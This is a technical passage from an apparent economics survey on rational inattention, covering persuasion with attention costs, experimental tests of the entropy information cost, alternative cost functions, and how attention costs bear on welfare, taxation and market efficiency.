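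| κ | Her belief after a message that favours state 1 | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No learning possible | 0.875 | −2.00 |
| 15 | 0.844 | −2.25 |
| Just above 6 | 0.79 | −2.67 |
| Below 6 | 1 | 0 |

As $\kappa$ falls, the receiver's own research gets easier, so the sender has to leave her less certain to keep her from investigating and then taking an extreme action. Her payoff falls until $\kappa$ reaches about 6. Below that, no message can keep her to a moderate action, so the sender tells her everything.

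### When the sender pays

Producing evidence costs money too. In *Costly Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) return to the prosecutor and the judge, but now the prosecutor pays $\kappa$ for each nat by which his investigation would reduce uncertainty, and the judge has no attention cost. Gentzkow and Kamenica measure the reduction from a fixed reference belief, here 50–50, rather than from the prior, because a drug trial costs the same whatever the people running it expect to find. The cost can still be written as a function of the judge's beliefs, so they can still use the concave envelope.

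At $\kappa=2$ the prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge with a belief in guilt of about 0.13 or 0.5, and she convicts 46% of the time. (The working paper's figures are 0.15 and 43%, because its formula weights each outcome by its probability under the prior, although its definition of the cost uses the reference belief.) Convictions fall because proving innocence is too costly, so the investigation exonerates more defendants on weaker evidence. The prosecutor stops investigating when $\kappa$ is a little above 10. The judge's payoff is 0.7 throughout, because whenever she convicts she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting.

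The same penalty rate has very different effects depending on who bears it and for what.

| Chance of conviction | Judge pays to listen | Judge can investigate for herself | Prosecutor pays to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| κ = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| κ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| κ = 2 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

A rise in $\kappa$ hurts the prosecutor if it makes it harder for the judge to listen or for him to investigate, and helps him if it deters the judge from checking. An applied modeller who adds an entropy penalty to a persuasion problem cannot predict even the direction of the effect without deciding which of these the penalty represents.

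### Sellers, buyers and crowds

Designers often control prices as well as information. In *Coarse Screening*, Sun and Zhang (2026) consider a seller who can investigate a buyer before deciding whether to sell and at what price, as a bank does when it buys credit data. The buyer first reports how much the good is worth to them. Because a buyer might report a slightly lower value to get a better price, the seller tests the report.

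In their main case, the cost of the test is proportional to a relative entropy that compares how likely each result is for a truthful buyer with how likely it is for the neighbouring type who would lie. The reference distribution is the distribution of results that a liar would produce, not a prior over states or a default over actions.

However many types of buyer there are, the seller never needs more than three test results for each report. The proof uses a graph like the one for consideration sets. Let $z$ be the likelihood ratio of a result, the liar's probability of producing it divided by the truthful buyer's. The seller's best payoff is piecewise linear in $z$, with one kink where the decision to sell switches and another where the price switches, which makes three pieces. Subtracting a strictly convex cost makes each piece strictly concave, and the concave envelope touches each piece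 at most once.

Three results are necessary only because limited liability keeps payments between zero and a cap. If the seller could set any payment, the truth-telling constraints would determine it, leaving only the decision to sell, and two results would be enough. A seller who also chose quality might need four. When the cost is mutual information, there can be one more result, which proves that the buyer did not lie.

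Investigation also softens the cut-off in a classic result of Roger Myerson, in which a seller who cannot investigate refuses every buyer below a certain value and serves everyone above it. Buyers close to the cut-off now trade with a probability that rises smoothly with their value, much like a logit curve but lower. Sun and Zhang show that investigation raises total welfare where the seller would otherwise have turned away buyers inefficiently, and lowers it where trade was already efficient, because there it only introduces distortions.

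Mensch studies a buyer who must spend attention to learn what a good is worth to her, so the seller's terms also affect how much she learns. *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, by Bloedel and Segal, considers a principal who buys information about a common state from a population of rationally inattentive people. A prediction market achieves the best possible outcome if these people are risk-neutral, but no mechanism comes close to it if they are risk-averse.

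Coarse information does not by itself show that anyone's attention is limited. In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) analyse a model with no attention cost, in which a seller controls both prices and what buyers know about their own values. The seller's best plan uses only finitely many signals and products, even if buyers' values vary continuously, because coarse information reduces the surplus that buyers keep.

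Persuasion can also look like inattention in choice data. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge convicts three in seven innocent defendants although she attends perfectly to every message. An analyst unaware of the prosecutor might attribute these mistakes to her attention cost. One clue to persuasion is that she never acquits a guilty defendant. Under the entropy penalty, someone who uses both verdicts makes both kinds of mistake, because certainty is never worth the attention it requires. Mensch's *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) gives a general test for a hidden sender whose preferences the analyst does not know. Each action must be optimal at the belief that the choices reveal. It must also be impossible to rearrange those beliefs so that the person makes the same choices in each state, on average across menus, but is sometimes left at her prior. If that were possible, the sender could have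 done just as well by sometimes saying nothing, which contradicts the assumption that he gains by persuading her.

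## Testing the entropy penalty on choice data and choosing another cost when it fails

A hidden sender can produce choices that look like inattention. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls the facts and the payoffs, so she can rule out a hidden sender and test the entropy penalty. The test is demanding because the penalty has only one free parameter, $\kappa$. Choices in one problem determine $\kappa$, and the model then predicts choices in every other problem.

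### What the penalty predicts

The experimenter records how often a person takes each action in each state. Bayes' rule turns these frequencies into the posterior $\gamma^a$ after each action, which she can compare with the ratio rule:

$$\ln\frac{\gamma^a(\omega)}{\gamma^b(\omega)} = \frac{u(a,\omega)-u(b,\omega)}{\kappa}.$$

The model makes four predictions that she can test separately.

- Within a problem, log odds are proportional to payoff differences, so every state and every pair of actions in use must give the same $\kappa$.
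- Posteriors stay the same when the prior changes, as long as the prior still lies between them.
- The response to incentives is fixed, so multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies the log odds by ten. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* calls the relative change in the posterior odds, for each unit of payoff divided by $\kappa$, the attention elasticity. It is always exactly 1 under an entropy penalty, whether the payoff difference is \$1 or \$1 million.
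- Only payoffs matter. If two states have the same payoffs, the person behaves the same way in both, even if one of them is much easier to recognise.

Someone who violates these predictions may still be choosing her information optimally under a different cost. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved that choices are consistent with some information cost if and only if they meet two conditions. Each action must be the best one given the posterior it reveals ("no improving action switches"). Swapping information structures between problems must also not raise her total payoff before attention costs ("no improving attention cycles").

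### Counting red balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) tested the general model and the entropy penalty in four experiments with students in New York. The details come from the working paper, Dean and Neligh (2018), which reaches the same conclusions. Subjects saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose an action whose payoff depended on the number of red ones. They knew the prior and had no time limit, so they could have been right every time by counting the balls, but few were. Each subject faced each problem 50 to 75 times.

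One experiment, with 28 subjects, tested whether attention responds to the menu. The screen showed 49 or 51 red balls with equal probability. Option $a$ always paid 50 points, each point being a 1% chance of winning a prize. Option $b$ paid less than 50 in state 1 and slightly more than 50 in state 2, so subjects had little reason to learn the state. Dean and Neligh then added option $c$, which paid 100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. This made the state worth learning, and subjects chose $b$ in state 2 56% of the time, up from 28%. Neither random utility nor signal detection theory, in which people receive a noisy signal whose quality does not depend on the menu, can explain this rise.

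In another experiment, 52 subjects chose between two actions, each of which paid a reward if it matched the state. The states were again 49 and 51 red balls. The last row of the table shows the $\kappa$ that the ratio rule implies for each average accuracy.

| Reward for a correct answer, points | 5 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 67% | 71% | 72.5% | 75% |
| Implied κ, points per nat | 7 | 45 | 72 | 86 |

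Accuracy rose with the reward, as any model of costly attention predicts, and 81% of the subjects showed no significant violation of the two general conditions. But the implied cost per nat, $\kappa$, rose twelvefold as the reward rose from 5 to 95 points. If $\kappa$ had stayed at the 7 points implied by the smallest reward, subjects would have made almost no mistakes at 95 points. The prediction that $\kappa$ is the same in both states of a given problem held up better, with estimates of 6.5 and 7.3 at 5 points and 83 and 89 at 95 points.

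The two general conditions also bound the cost without assuming a formula for it. Suppose the average subject is one person. At a reward of 5 points she preferred 67% accuracy to 71%, so the extra accuracy costs her at least 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. At 40 points she preferred 71%, so it costs at most 1.6. Adding the bounds for each step from 67% to 75% gives a total cost between 2.6 and 5.0 points. An entropy penalty with $\kappa = 7$ gives only 0.5.

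Averages exaggerate the failure, because a group of people with different attention costs responds more gradually than any one of them would. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each subject's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly with the reward than the entropy penalty predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster. Differences between people therefore do not explain the whole failure, although many individuals' choices are consistent with the penalty.

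The prediction about priors did better. In the third experiment, 54 subjects distinguished 47 from 53 red balls for \$10 while the prior probability of state 1 rose from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. Under the entropy penalty, a subject whose posterior was 0.7 at even odds should keep the same posteriors when the prior is 0.6 and stop looking when it reaches 0.75. About 30% of subjects who were predicted to stop always chose the likelier action, compared with at most 13% of those predicted to keep looking. The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of those predicted to stop did not. Among the others, only one of six comparisons found a significant change in posteriors, which is weak support because two of the three groups had ten people or fewer.

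The prediction that only payoffs matter failed clearly. In the last experiment, 23 subjects judged whether the number of red balls was in the lower or upper half of a range. The range was centred on 50 and contained 8 to 20 equally likely numbers. Accuracy should have been the same for every number in a half, but it rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from the threshold. Telling 50 balls from 51 is harder than telling 50 from 60, and a mutual-information cost does not account for this difference. Dean and Neligh cite another experiment, by Dewan and Neligh, that found the same failure in a different perceptual task.

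### Attention weights from outside the laboratory

Gabaix collects estimates of the attention weight $m$ from studies of how strongly people respond to variables such as sales taxes and shipping charges. The average is 0.44, and the weight tends to be higher where more is at stake. These estimates are good evidence that people respond only partly to such variables and that their attention depends on incentives.

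These studies provide much less evidence about the form of the cost. Each one measures an average response, which, as shown earlier, can be the same under the sparse max with linear cost, the entropy penalty, and a population whose members have different fixed costs. Comparing weights across studies also doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, because the people and products differ too.

Taubinsky and Rees-Jones varied the stakes within one online shopping experiment, which makes it a more informative test. Shoppers reacted to ordinary sales taxes as if the taxes were a quarter of their true size, a weight of 0.25. When the taxes were tripled, the weight rose to about 0.5. Tripling a tax multiplies its variance by nine, so the formula $1-\kappa/\sigma^2$, which the entropy penalty shares with the linear sparse max, predicts a rise from 0.25 to 0.92. The quadratic sparse max predicts a rise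 to 0.75. Attention therefore responded less to the stakes than either formula implies, as it did in the laboratory, though the shoppers differed in their weights.

### The property that singles out entropy

A posterior-separable cost charges for beliefs through a convex function $T$:

$$K = \sum_\gamma \tau(\gamma)\,T(\gamma) - T(\mu).$$

If $T$ is the same function for every prior, the cost is uniformly posterior-separable, and the posteriors do not change when the prior moves between them. The entropy cost, mutual information, is the case $T = \kappa\sum_\omega\gamma(\omega)\ln\gamma(\omega)$. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) prove in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* that it is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost that satisfies invariance under compression. This property requires that when two states have the same payoffs for every action, merging them into one state with their combined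 probability never changes behaviour.

The logarithm comes from a short argument. Caplin and colleagues first show that, with at least four states, invariance forces $T$ to be a sum of the same function of each state's probability. Let $f$ be the derivative of that function. Suppose states 1 and 2 have equal payoffs, and let $s$ be state 1's share of their combined prior probability. If the combined posterior probability of the two states is $x$ after action $a$ and $y$ after action $b$, then the posteriors on state 1 are $sx$ and $sy$, because invariance means that her choice probabilities do not depend on $s$. At an optimum, $f(sx)-f(sy)$ must equal a quantity that depends only on payoffs and on her beliefs about the other states, so it cannot change with $s$. Differentiating with respect to $s$ and multiplying by $s$ gives

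$$sx\,f'(sx) = sy\,f'(sy).$$

So $zf'(z)$ equals the same constant, $\kappa$, for every probability $z$. Then $f(z) = \kappa\ln z$ plus a constant, and integrating again gives entropy. The rest of the proof shows that the derivatives exist and that $\kappa$ is the same for any number of states.

In the version published in 2022, as Dean summarises it, two axioms about behaviour together distinguish the entropy cost from other posterior-separable costs. "Locally invariant posteriors" is the prediction about priors, and "only payoffs matter" is the prediction about states. The red-ball subjects plainly violated the second axiom but violated the first only in part, so a uniformly posterior-separable cost other than entropy is a natural candidate.

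Caplin and colleagues also show how to recover the whole cost function from choices, if the data contain enough different problems. In the simple case of two equally likely states and a reward $r$ for matching, a person stops learning when the marginal cost of accuracy equals the reward. The cost of reaching accuracy $A$ is therefore

$$K(A) = \int_{1/2}^{A} r(P)\,dP,$$

where $r(P)$ is the reward at which she chooses accuracy $P$. The bounds of 2.6 and 5.0 points are a crude version of this integral, with four rewards instead of all of them.

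### Why logit-like choices do not identify the cost

Many economists have data from only one market and never see choices under different priors. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau et al., 2020) shows why a good logit fit to such data does not support the entropy penalty.

In an additive random-utility model, a person takes the action with the highest $v_a+\varepsilon_a$, where $\varepsilon_a$ is a random taste. Let $W(v)$ be the expected value of that maximum. The derivatives of $W$ are the choice probabilities. Now define

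$$\Psi(p) = \max_v\Big\{\sum_a p_a v_a - W(v)\Big\}.$$

With Gumbel errors, $\Psi(p)$ is $\sum_a p_a\ln p_a$, so $-\Psi$ is a generalised entropy that changes with the distribution of tastes. Suppose an inattentive person incurs the cost

$$\kappa\Big[\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)\,\Psi\big(P(\cdot\mid\omega)\big)-\Psi\big(P(\cdot)\big)\Big].$$

If she uses every action, the first-order condition implies that her choices in state $\omega$ are exactly those of the random-utility model with $v_a = u(a,\omega)/\kappa + c_a$, where the constants $c_a$ depend on her overall choice probabilities but not on the state. An analyst who fits this model with a constant for each option therefore gets a perfect fit and cannot tell whether the constants reflect inattention or taste.

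In the running example at $\kappa=0.5$, choice data from two states can't distinguish the entropy penalty from a probit model, which has normal errors. The entropy penalty gives action 1 a probability of 0.96 in state 1 and 0.30 in state 2. The probit model matches both numbers if the payoff difference has a coefficient of 1.13 and action 1 has a constant of 0.62. A change in the prior separates the two explanations, because it changes the constants for an inattentive person but not for a person with random tastes.

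In this family, the person still incurs a cost for departing from a reference distribution, her overall choice probabilities, but relative entropy measures the departure only in the logit case. Bloedel and colleagues point out that some of these costs are lower for a more informative signal than for a less informative one, so they do not always make sense as the cost of acquiring information.

### Costs with a slower response to incentives

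Dean and Neligh try two repairs for the slow response. One raises mutual information to a power:

$$K = \kappa\, I^{\sigma}.$$

Their estimate of the exponent for the reward experiment is $\sigma = 4.23$. Going from 67% to 75% accuracy raises mutual information from 0.059 to 0.131 nats, so the marginal cost of a nat rises about thirteenfold, close to the twelvefold rise in the table. The Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, falls from 379 with the entropy penalty to 55 with the estimated exponent.

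A weaker form of the relative-entropy criterion still holds. The weighted logit formula applies with the marginal cost in place of $\kappa$, and the reference distribution is still the decision maker's overall choice probabilities. But the marginal cost differs across problems, so an analyst cannot estimate $\kappa$ in one setting and use it in another. The cost function is also no longer posterior-separable, so her posteriors may change with the prior.

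Their other repair keeps posterior separability and replaces entropy with the generalised entropy of Shorrocks:

$$T_\rho(\gamma) = \frac{1}{(\rho-1)(\rho-2)}\left[\frac1n\sum_\omega \big(n\gamma(\omega)\big)^{2-\rho}-1\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of states. As $\rho$ approaches 1 this becomes Shannon entropy, apart from its sign and a change of scale and origin. The estimate is $\rho = 13.4$, which makes it extremely costly for her to come close to ruling out a state. The fit is as good as that of the power cost (56 against 55), and posteriors stay put when the prior moves. The price is the loss of the logit formula and of any default over actions. What remains is a cost of moving beliefs away from the prior, measured by something other than relative entropy. Neither repair helps with the last experiment, because both treat states with equal payoffs alike.

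### Costs that depend on which states are similar

Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford handle similarity by grouping states into overlapping neighbourhoods $X_1,\dots,X_I$, each with its own price. The cost is

$$K = \sum_i \kappa_i\,\mu(X_i)\; I(\text{state};\text{signal}\mid X_i),$$

so the person incurs a charge for whatever her signal reveals about the state within each neighbourhood. States that share more neighbourhoods are harder to tell apart. Hébert and Woodford derive such costs from a process in which a person gathers information bit by bit. Dean and Neligh use one neighbourhood that contains every state and a small one for each pair of adjacent numbers of balls.

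Relative entropy survives here, with several reference distributions at once. By the same identity as before, each term equals

$$\kappa_i\sum_{\omega\in X_i}\mu(\omega)\,D\big(P(\cdot\mid\omega)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid X_i)\big),$$

where $P(\cdot\mid X_i)$ is her average behaviour in the neighbourhood. She can again treat these averages as fixed when she adjusts her behaviour in one state. Her optimal choice probabilities are then proportional to

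$$e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa_\omega}\prod_{i:\,\omega\in X_i}P(a\mid X_i)^{\kappa_i/\kappa_\omega}, \qquad \kappa_\omega = \sum_{i:\,\omega\in X_i}\kappa_i.$$

The default in each state is thus a geometric average of what she does overall and what she does in similar states, so her behaviour changes smoothly across a threshold.

Dean and Neligh's estimates from the last experiment are 5.40 for the large neighbourhood and 5.04 for each small one. With eight states and a \$10 reward, the formula gives an accuracy of about 75% for the two numbers next to the threshold and 84% to 86% for the rest. The entropy penalty, at its best estimate of 7.38, gives 79% everywhere. Using neighbourhoods lowers the information criterion from 485 to 326, but the modeller has to decide which states are neighbours. It also doesn't correct the entropy penalty's predictions about incentives, since with only two states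 in one shared neighbourhood the cost reduces to the entropy penalty. Fitting both experiments together requires both neighbourhoods and generalised entropy, which score 647 in combination, compared with 1,689 for the entropy penalty and 1,690 for neighbourhoods alone.

Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz start from what a cost of information ought to satisfy. A more informative signal should cost more, two independent samples should cost twice as much as one, and a sample that arrives with probability one half should cost half as much as one that always arrives. With a continuity condition, these axioms lead to

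$$K = \sum_{\omega\ne\omega'}\beta(\omega,\omega')\;D\big(P(\cdot\mid\omega)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid\omega')\big).$$

Each weight $\beta(\omega,\omega')$ measures how hard it is to tell one state from another, so the weights can be smaller for states that are farther apart. Mutual information violates the axiom about two samples. If two states are equally likely, a signal that is right 90% of the time carries 0.368 nats, but two independent copies carry only 0.514. No number of copies carries more than 0.693 nats, so the penalty is bounded however many a person buys. That bound is hard to accept if each copy is a laboratory test with a fixed fee.

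This cost still uses relative entropy, but it compares the person's behaviour in each state directly with her behaviour in every other state, so it has no reference distribution to act as a default. With $n$ states there are up to $n(n-1)$ weights to set. Bloedel and colleagues note the further difficulty that they know of no simple formula for the choices this cost produces, although the cost itself has one.

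They propose a compromise, nested Shannon entropy, in which the analyst groups similar states into nests. The person first learns which nest contains the true state and then learns about the states within it. Choices under this cost resemble those in the nested logit model, a standard tool in demand estimation. In a simple discrimination task, accuracy follows the S-shaped curve that psychologists find in experiments.

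### Other distances from a reference

The choice of a default by the person herself does not depend on relative entropy. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* replaces it with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ and lets her choose the reference distribution that makes her behaviour cheapest:

$$I_\alpha = \min_q\;\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_{\omega,a}\mu(\omega)\,P(a\mid\omega)^{\alpha}\,q(a)^{1-\alpha}.$$

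As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes mutual information. The optimal reference, called the barycentre, weights each action in proportion to $\big(\sum_\omega\mu(\omega)P(a\mid\omega)^\alpha\big)^{1/\alpha}$, so it generally differs from her overall choice probabilities. For the imperfect signal in the running example, the overall probabilities are (0.75, 0.25), but the barycentre at $\alpha = 2$ is (0.665, 0.335).

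Under this cost, the response to incentives can vary, and for $\alpha$ above 1 a person may learn the state with certainty, which never happens under the entropy penalty. For example, with two equally likely states, $\alpha = 2$ and a reward of at least $2\kappa$, she always chooses correctly. Analysts can still solve the problem with a version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. But the cost treats states with equal payoffs alike, and posteriors are no longer fixed.

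Bloedel and colleagues go further and allow almost any convex penalty. Their *f*-information is

$$I_f = \min_q\sum_a q(a)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(a\mid\omega_1)}{q(a)},\dots,\frac{P(a\mid\omega_n)}{q(a)}\right),$$

where $f$ is zero when all the ratios equal 1. The family includes mutual information and every posterior-separable cost. In the simplest case, Csiszár information, $f$ is the prior-weighted sum of one convex function $\phi$ applied to each ratio, and choices satisfy

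$$P(a\mid\omega) = q(a)\; g\!\left(\frac{u(a,\omega)}{\kappa}-\lambda(\omega)\right),$$

where $g$ is the inverse of the derivative of $\phi$, and $\lambda(\omega)$ makes the probabilities in each state sum to 1. For mutual information, $\phi(x) = x\ln x - x+1$ and $g$ is the exponential function, which gives back the weighted logit. Otherwise the structure of the criterion survives, with a default and a penalty for leaving it, but both the divergence and the default are different. Bloedel and colleagues interpret $q(a)$ as the salience of an action.

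With two equally likely states, Csiszár information can fit any accuracy curve that rises smoothly with the reward, given a suitable $\phi$. The reward experiment therefore could not reject it, and testing it requires changing the prior or the menu.

### Separate charges for states and options

None of these costs explains why people buy an option that is worse than another in every state, but the separate cost of finding the right option, described earlier, does. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, derives the second term of the cost $\kappa[I + w\,D(P(\cdot)\,\|\,\phi)]$ from axioms and interprets $\phi$ more broadly, as the mix of options a person would come across without looking for anything in particular.

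Suppose a person filters the options on sale, which have distribution $\phi$, until the remaining mix is the one she wants. Suppose also that the filtering cost for each remaining option depends only on the factor by which filtering makes it more common, and that filtering in two stages costs the same as filtering in one. If $\ell(r)$ is the cost for a factor $r$, then $\ell(rs)=\ell(r)+\ell(s)$, and the only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm. Averaging this cost over the remaining options gives a multiple of the relative entropy of the remaining mix from $\phi$.

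This is the strongest case for a relative-entropy criterion with a fixed reference distribution, because an analyst can sometimes observe $\phi$, for example as shares of shelf space. The entry of a new product can also be used to estimate $w$. If the relative exposure of two existing products stays the same, their log odds in each state should change by $1-w$ times the change in their overall log odds. For example, if the overall log odds rise by 0.2 and the log odds in each state rise by 0.1, then $w$ is 0.5. The separate charge does not correct the response to incentives or the failure to account for similarity between states.

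The table compares each cost function with the results of the reward experiment. Accuracy was 67% when the reward was 5 points and 75% when it was 95 points, so for a single average subject the marginal cost of accuracy must be 19 times as high at 75% as at 67%.

| Cost | Ratio of marginal costs (data: 19) | Posteriors stay put when the prior moves | Similar states harder to tell apart | Reference distribution |
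|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | 1.55 | Yes | No | Overall choice probabilities |
| Power of mutual information, σ = 4.23 | 20 | No | No | Overall choice probabilities, with a price that varies |
| Generalised entropy, ρ = 13.4 | 31 | Yes | No | Prior over states only |
| Neighbourhoods | 1.55 | Yes | Yes | Average behaviour in each neighbourhood |
| Constant marginal cost | 1.65 | No | Yes | None |
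| α-mutual information | At most 1.73 | No | No | Barycentre |
| Csiszár information | Any above 1 | No | No | Salience of each action |
| Separate charges | 1.55 | No | No | Options on sale and overall choice probabilities |

Generalised entropy overshoots here because it is estimated from all four rewards. The α-mutual information family varies the response to incentives, but no value of $\alpha$ comes close to matching the data. Fitting the data requires a cost that rises very steeply with accuracy, and a different divergence with a fixed cost per unit does not necessarily provide one.

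### Testing through preferences over menus

An analyst can also study what a person who has not yet learned anything would give up for a particular menu. This requires no record of the state. In *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, de Oliveira and Mensch (2026) ask which preferences over menus come from a posterior-separable cost. They start from a person who acquires information optimally under some cost, and add two axioms.

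Under the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, if a decision maker is indifferent between two overlapping menus, $F$ and $G$, and the menu of options they share, then she must also be indifferent between these and the menu that combines $F$ and $G$.

A fixed fee violates this axiom. Suppose that in the running example a person can learn the state only by paying 0.25, and a safe option pays 0.7. With the safe option and action 1, paying the fee gives her 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66, so she takes the safe option. With the safe option and action 2, paying gives her 0.54, so she again takes the safe option. With all three options, she pays the fee and matches her action to the state, because this gives her 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which is more than 0.7.

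Ignorance equivalence requires that, for every menu, there is a single act that the decision maker values as much as the menu, and that adding this act to the menu does not raise the menu's value. The act is like the sure amount of money that a person would accept in place of a gamble. In the running example at $\kappa = 0.5$, the act pays $\kappa\ln Z(\omega)$ in each state, which is 0.885 in state 1 and 0.462 in state 2. Its expected payoff is 0.758, which equals the value of the problem. She is indifferent between taking this act without learning anything and learning as she did before the act was added.

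De Oliveira and Mensch prove that the two axioms hold if and only if the cost is posterior-separable and sufficiently smooth. Smoothness ensures that only one plane rests on the humps in the concave envelope. The fixed fee shows why this condition is necessary. If the decision maker can randomise over whether to pay, the fee is equivalent to a posterior-separable cost with a kink at the prior, where more than one line can rest on the graph.

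An experimenter can use the theorem to reject the power cost, which is not posterior-separable and so must violate at least one of the two axioms. She cannot use it to establish an entropy penalty, because generalised entropy, neighbourhood costs and constant marginal costs also satisfy both axioms. To establish one, she would also have to test whether people behave the same way in states with equal payoffs, which Dean and Neligh's subjects did not do.

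## Deciding whether attention costs count as welfare

Suppose an analyst has found an attention cost function that predicts a person's choices well when she is assumed to maximise her expected payoff minus that cost. This difference measures her welfare only if attention really makes her worse off by the amount subtracted. Accurate predictions don't show that it does, because they require only that she behave as if she maximised the difference.

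In the running example, the verdict on a policy can depend on whether attention costs count as welfare. Let $\kappa$ be 0.5, and suppose a regulator makes the person work out the state before she acts, say by requiring her to complete a long questionnaire. Her action then always matches the state, but she has to process all 0.611 nats of uncertainty in the prior instead of the 0.246 she would have chosen.

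| | Expected payoff | Attention cost | Payoff after attention cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ignores the state | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 |
| She chooses her own attention | 0.881 | 0.123 | 0.758 |
| The regulator forces full attention | 1 | 0.305 | 0.695 |

Forced attention raises her expected payoff by 0.119. After subtracting attention costs, she is 0.063 worse off than without the policy, and slightly worse off than if she had never looked. If less than about 65% of the estimated cost is a real loss to her, the policy helps her. The two measures can conflict when a policy makes her work harder. If the regulator could tell her the state at no effort to her, she would gain on both.

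### Three ways to treat the penalty

*Inattentive Economies* (Angeletos and Sastry, 2024) counts attention costs in full when measuring welfare. Its social planner cannot remove people's cognitive limits and respects their attention costs just as it respects their tastes for goods. Someone who stops reading the small print to save effort is therefore not making a mistake by the planner's standard.

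This argument combines two claims: that attention takes real effort, and that people choose the right amount of it. The second can be false even if the first is true. Suppose attention costs 0.25 per nat but the person behaves as if it cost 0.5. Net of the true attention cost, her own choices give her 0.819, forced attention would give her 0.847, and the best choice would give her 0.852. So a regulator who counts every attention cost might still have a reason to intervene.

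Gabaix leaves out attention costs and judges people by the utility of the goods they end up with. By this measure, his shopper who mistook a price of 2 for a price of 1 is as badly off as if she had lost about 6% of her budget. The figure is the same whether checking the price would have taken a second or an hour.

One argument for leaving attention costs out of welfare is that people do not fully control their attention. Gabaix gives the example of someone who cannot stop thinking about a bad breakup during an exam, and notes that large red type can attract attention whether or not the message is useful. If a person did not choose to ignore something, the fact that she ignored it is not evidence that attending to it would have been costly.

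Farhi and Gabaix (2020), in *Optimal Taxation with Behavioral Agents*, rework the standard theory of taxation for people who misperceive taxes or make other mistakes. Their framework covers taxes that raise revenue, taxes that correct harm to others, and income taxes, and it also includes nudges. A short calculation shows how inattention changes the first of these. Suppose a shopper gives a small tax $\tau$ a weight of $m$, and her demand has elasticity $\psi$. She reduces her purchases by a fraction $\psi m\tau$, which costs her about $\tfrac12\psi m^2\tau^2$ for each dollar she used to spend. To raise revenue at the lowest total loss, a government should therefore set each tax in proportion to

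$$\frac{1}{m^2\psi}.$$

Ramsey's classic rule is the case $m = 1$. If shoppers give one tax half the weight they give another and the elasticities are equal, the less noticeable tax should be four times as high.

With a fixed $m$, attention costs would not change this answer, because shoppers make the same effort at every tax rate. Attention costs matter if shoppers become more attentive as the tax rises. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, estimate that allowing for this response raises the efficiency cost of taxation by 336%. They also find that differences between shoppers raise it by at least 200%, because the loss depends on the square of $m$. For example, if a quarter of shoppers notice the tax fully and the others ignore it, the average of $m^2$ is 0.25, four times the square of the average $m$ (0.0625). Whether to add the effort of noticing a higher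 tax to these losses depends on whether one sides with Gabaix or with Angeletos and Sastry.

A more sceptical view is that the penalty only describes behaviour, and that treating it as a welfare cost requires other evidence. The analyst estimates $\kappa$ from choices, and different processes can produce the same choices. For example, the weighted logit formula also describes the wealth of investors who learn nothing about the state. Even if attention is costly, choices may not reveal the whole cost. Angeletos and Sastry construct a case in which everyone's cost includes an extra term that depends only on market prices. Because no single person can affect prices, the term changes everyone's welfare but not their behaviour.

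This view resembles the work of B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who rank options without modeling the mind. In their approach, option $x$ is better than option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. The ranking needs no attention cost, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked. It can also be wrong, since the person may have passed over $y$ only because she never noticed it.

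### Markets with inattentive buyers

The first welfare theorem states that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no rearrangement of goods could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Gabaix proves that with inattentive consumers, the theorem holds if and only if everyone perceives the same relative prices.

For example, suppose two people each own 1.8 units of good 1 and 1 unit of good 2, and both have utility $\ln c_1 + \ln c_2$. One sees the true prices, and the other always thinks the two goods cost the same. The market clears when good 2 costs three times as much as good 1. The attentive person consumes 2.4 units of good 1 and 0.8 of good 2, and the inattentive one consumes 1.2 of each. If the attentive person gave up 0.2 units of good 1 for 0.1 units of good 2, both would be better off. They do not make this trade because they disagree about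 what good 2 costs.

If both gave the price of good 2 a weight of 0.5, each would keep what she owns, and no trade could improve on that. But good 2 would cost 2.6 instead of the 1.8 it would cost with full attention. The price rises twice as far from its default of 1 because people respond to only half of any change. Gabaix shows more generally that an attention weight of $m$ multiplies price movements by $1/m$. Volatile prices alone are therefore not a sign of inefficiency.

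Angeletos and Sastry analyse an economy with noisy signals, in which everyone consumes coconuts and money. A person gets utility $x - \tfrac12x^2$ from $x$ coconuts, plus one unit of utility from each unit of money. The supply of coconuts, $\xi$, is random with mean 0 and variance 1, which is unrealistic but keeps the algebra simple. Let $\rho$ be the squared correlation between a person's signal and the price. If everyone has the same $\rho$, the price is $1-\xi/\rho$, so it again moves $1/\rho$ times as far as it would with full attention. The average payoff before attention costs is $-1/(2\rho)$.

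Let attention cost $\kappa=2$ per nat. People choose $\rho=0.5$, which gives a payoff of −1 and an attention cost of 0.693. A planner who required $\rho=0.8$ would raise the payoff to −0.625 but also raise the attention cost to 1.609. As in the forced-attention example, counting attention costs turns the policy's welfare gain into a loss.

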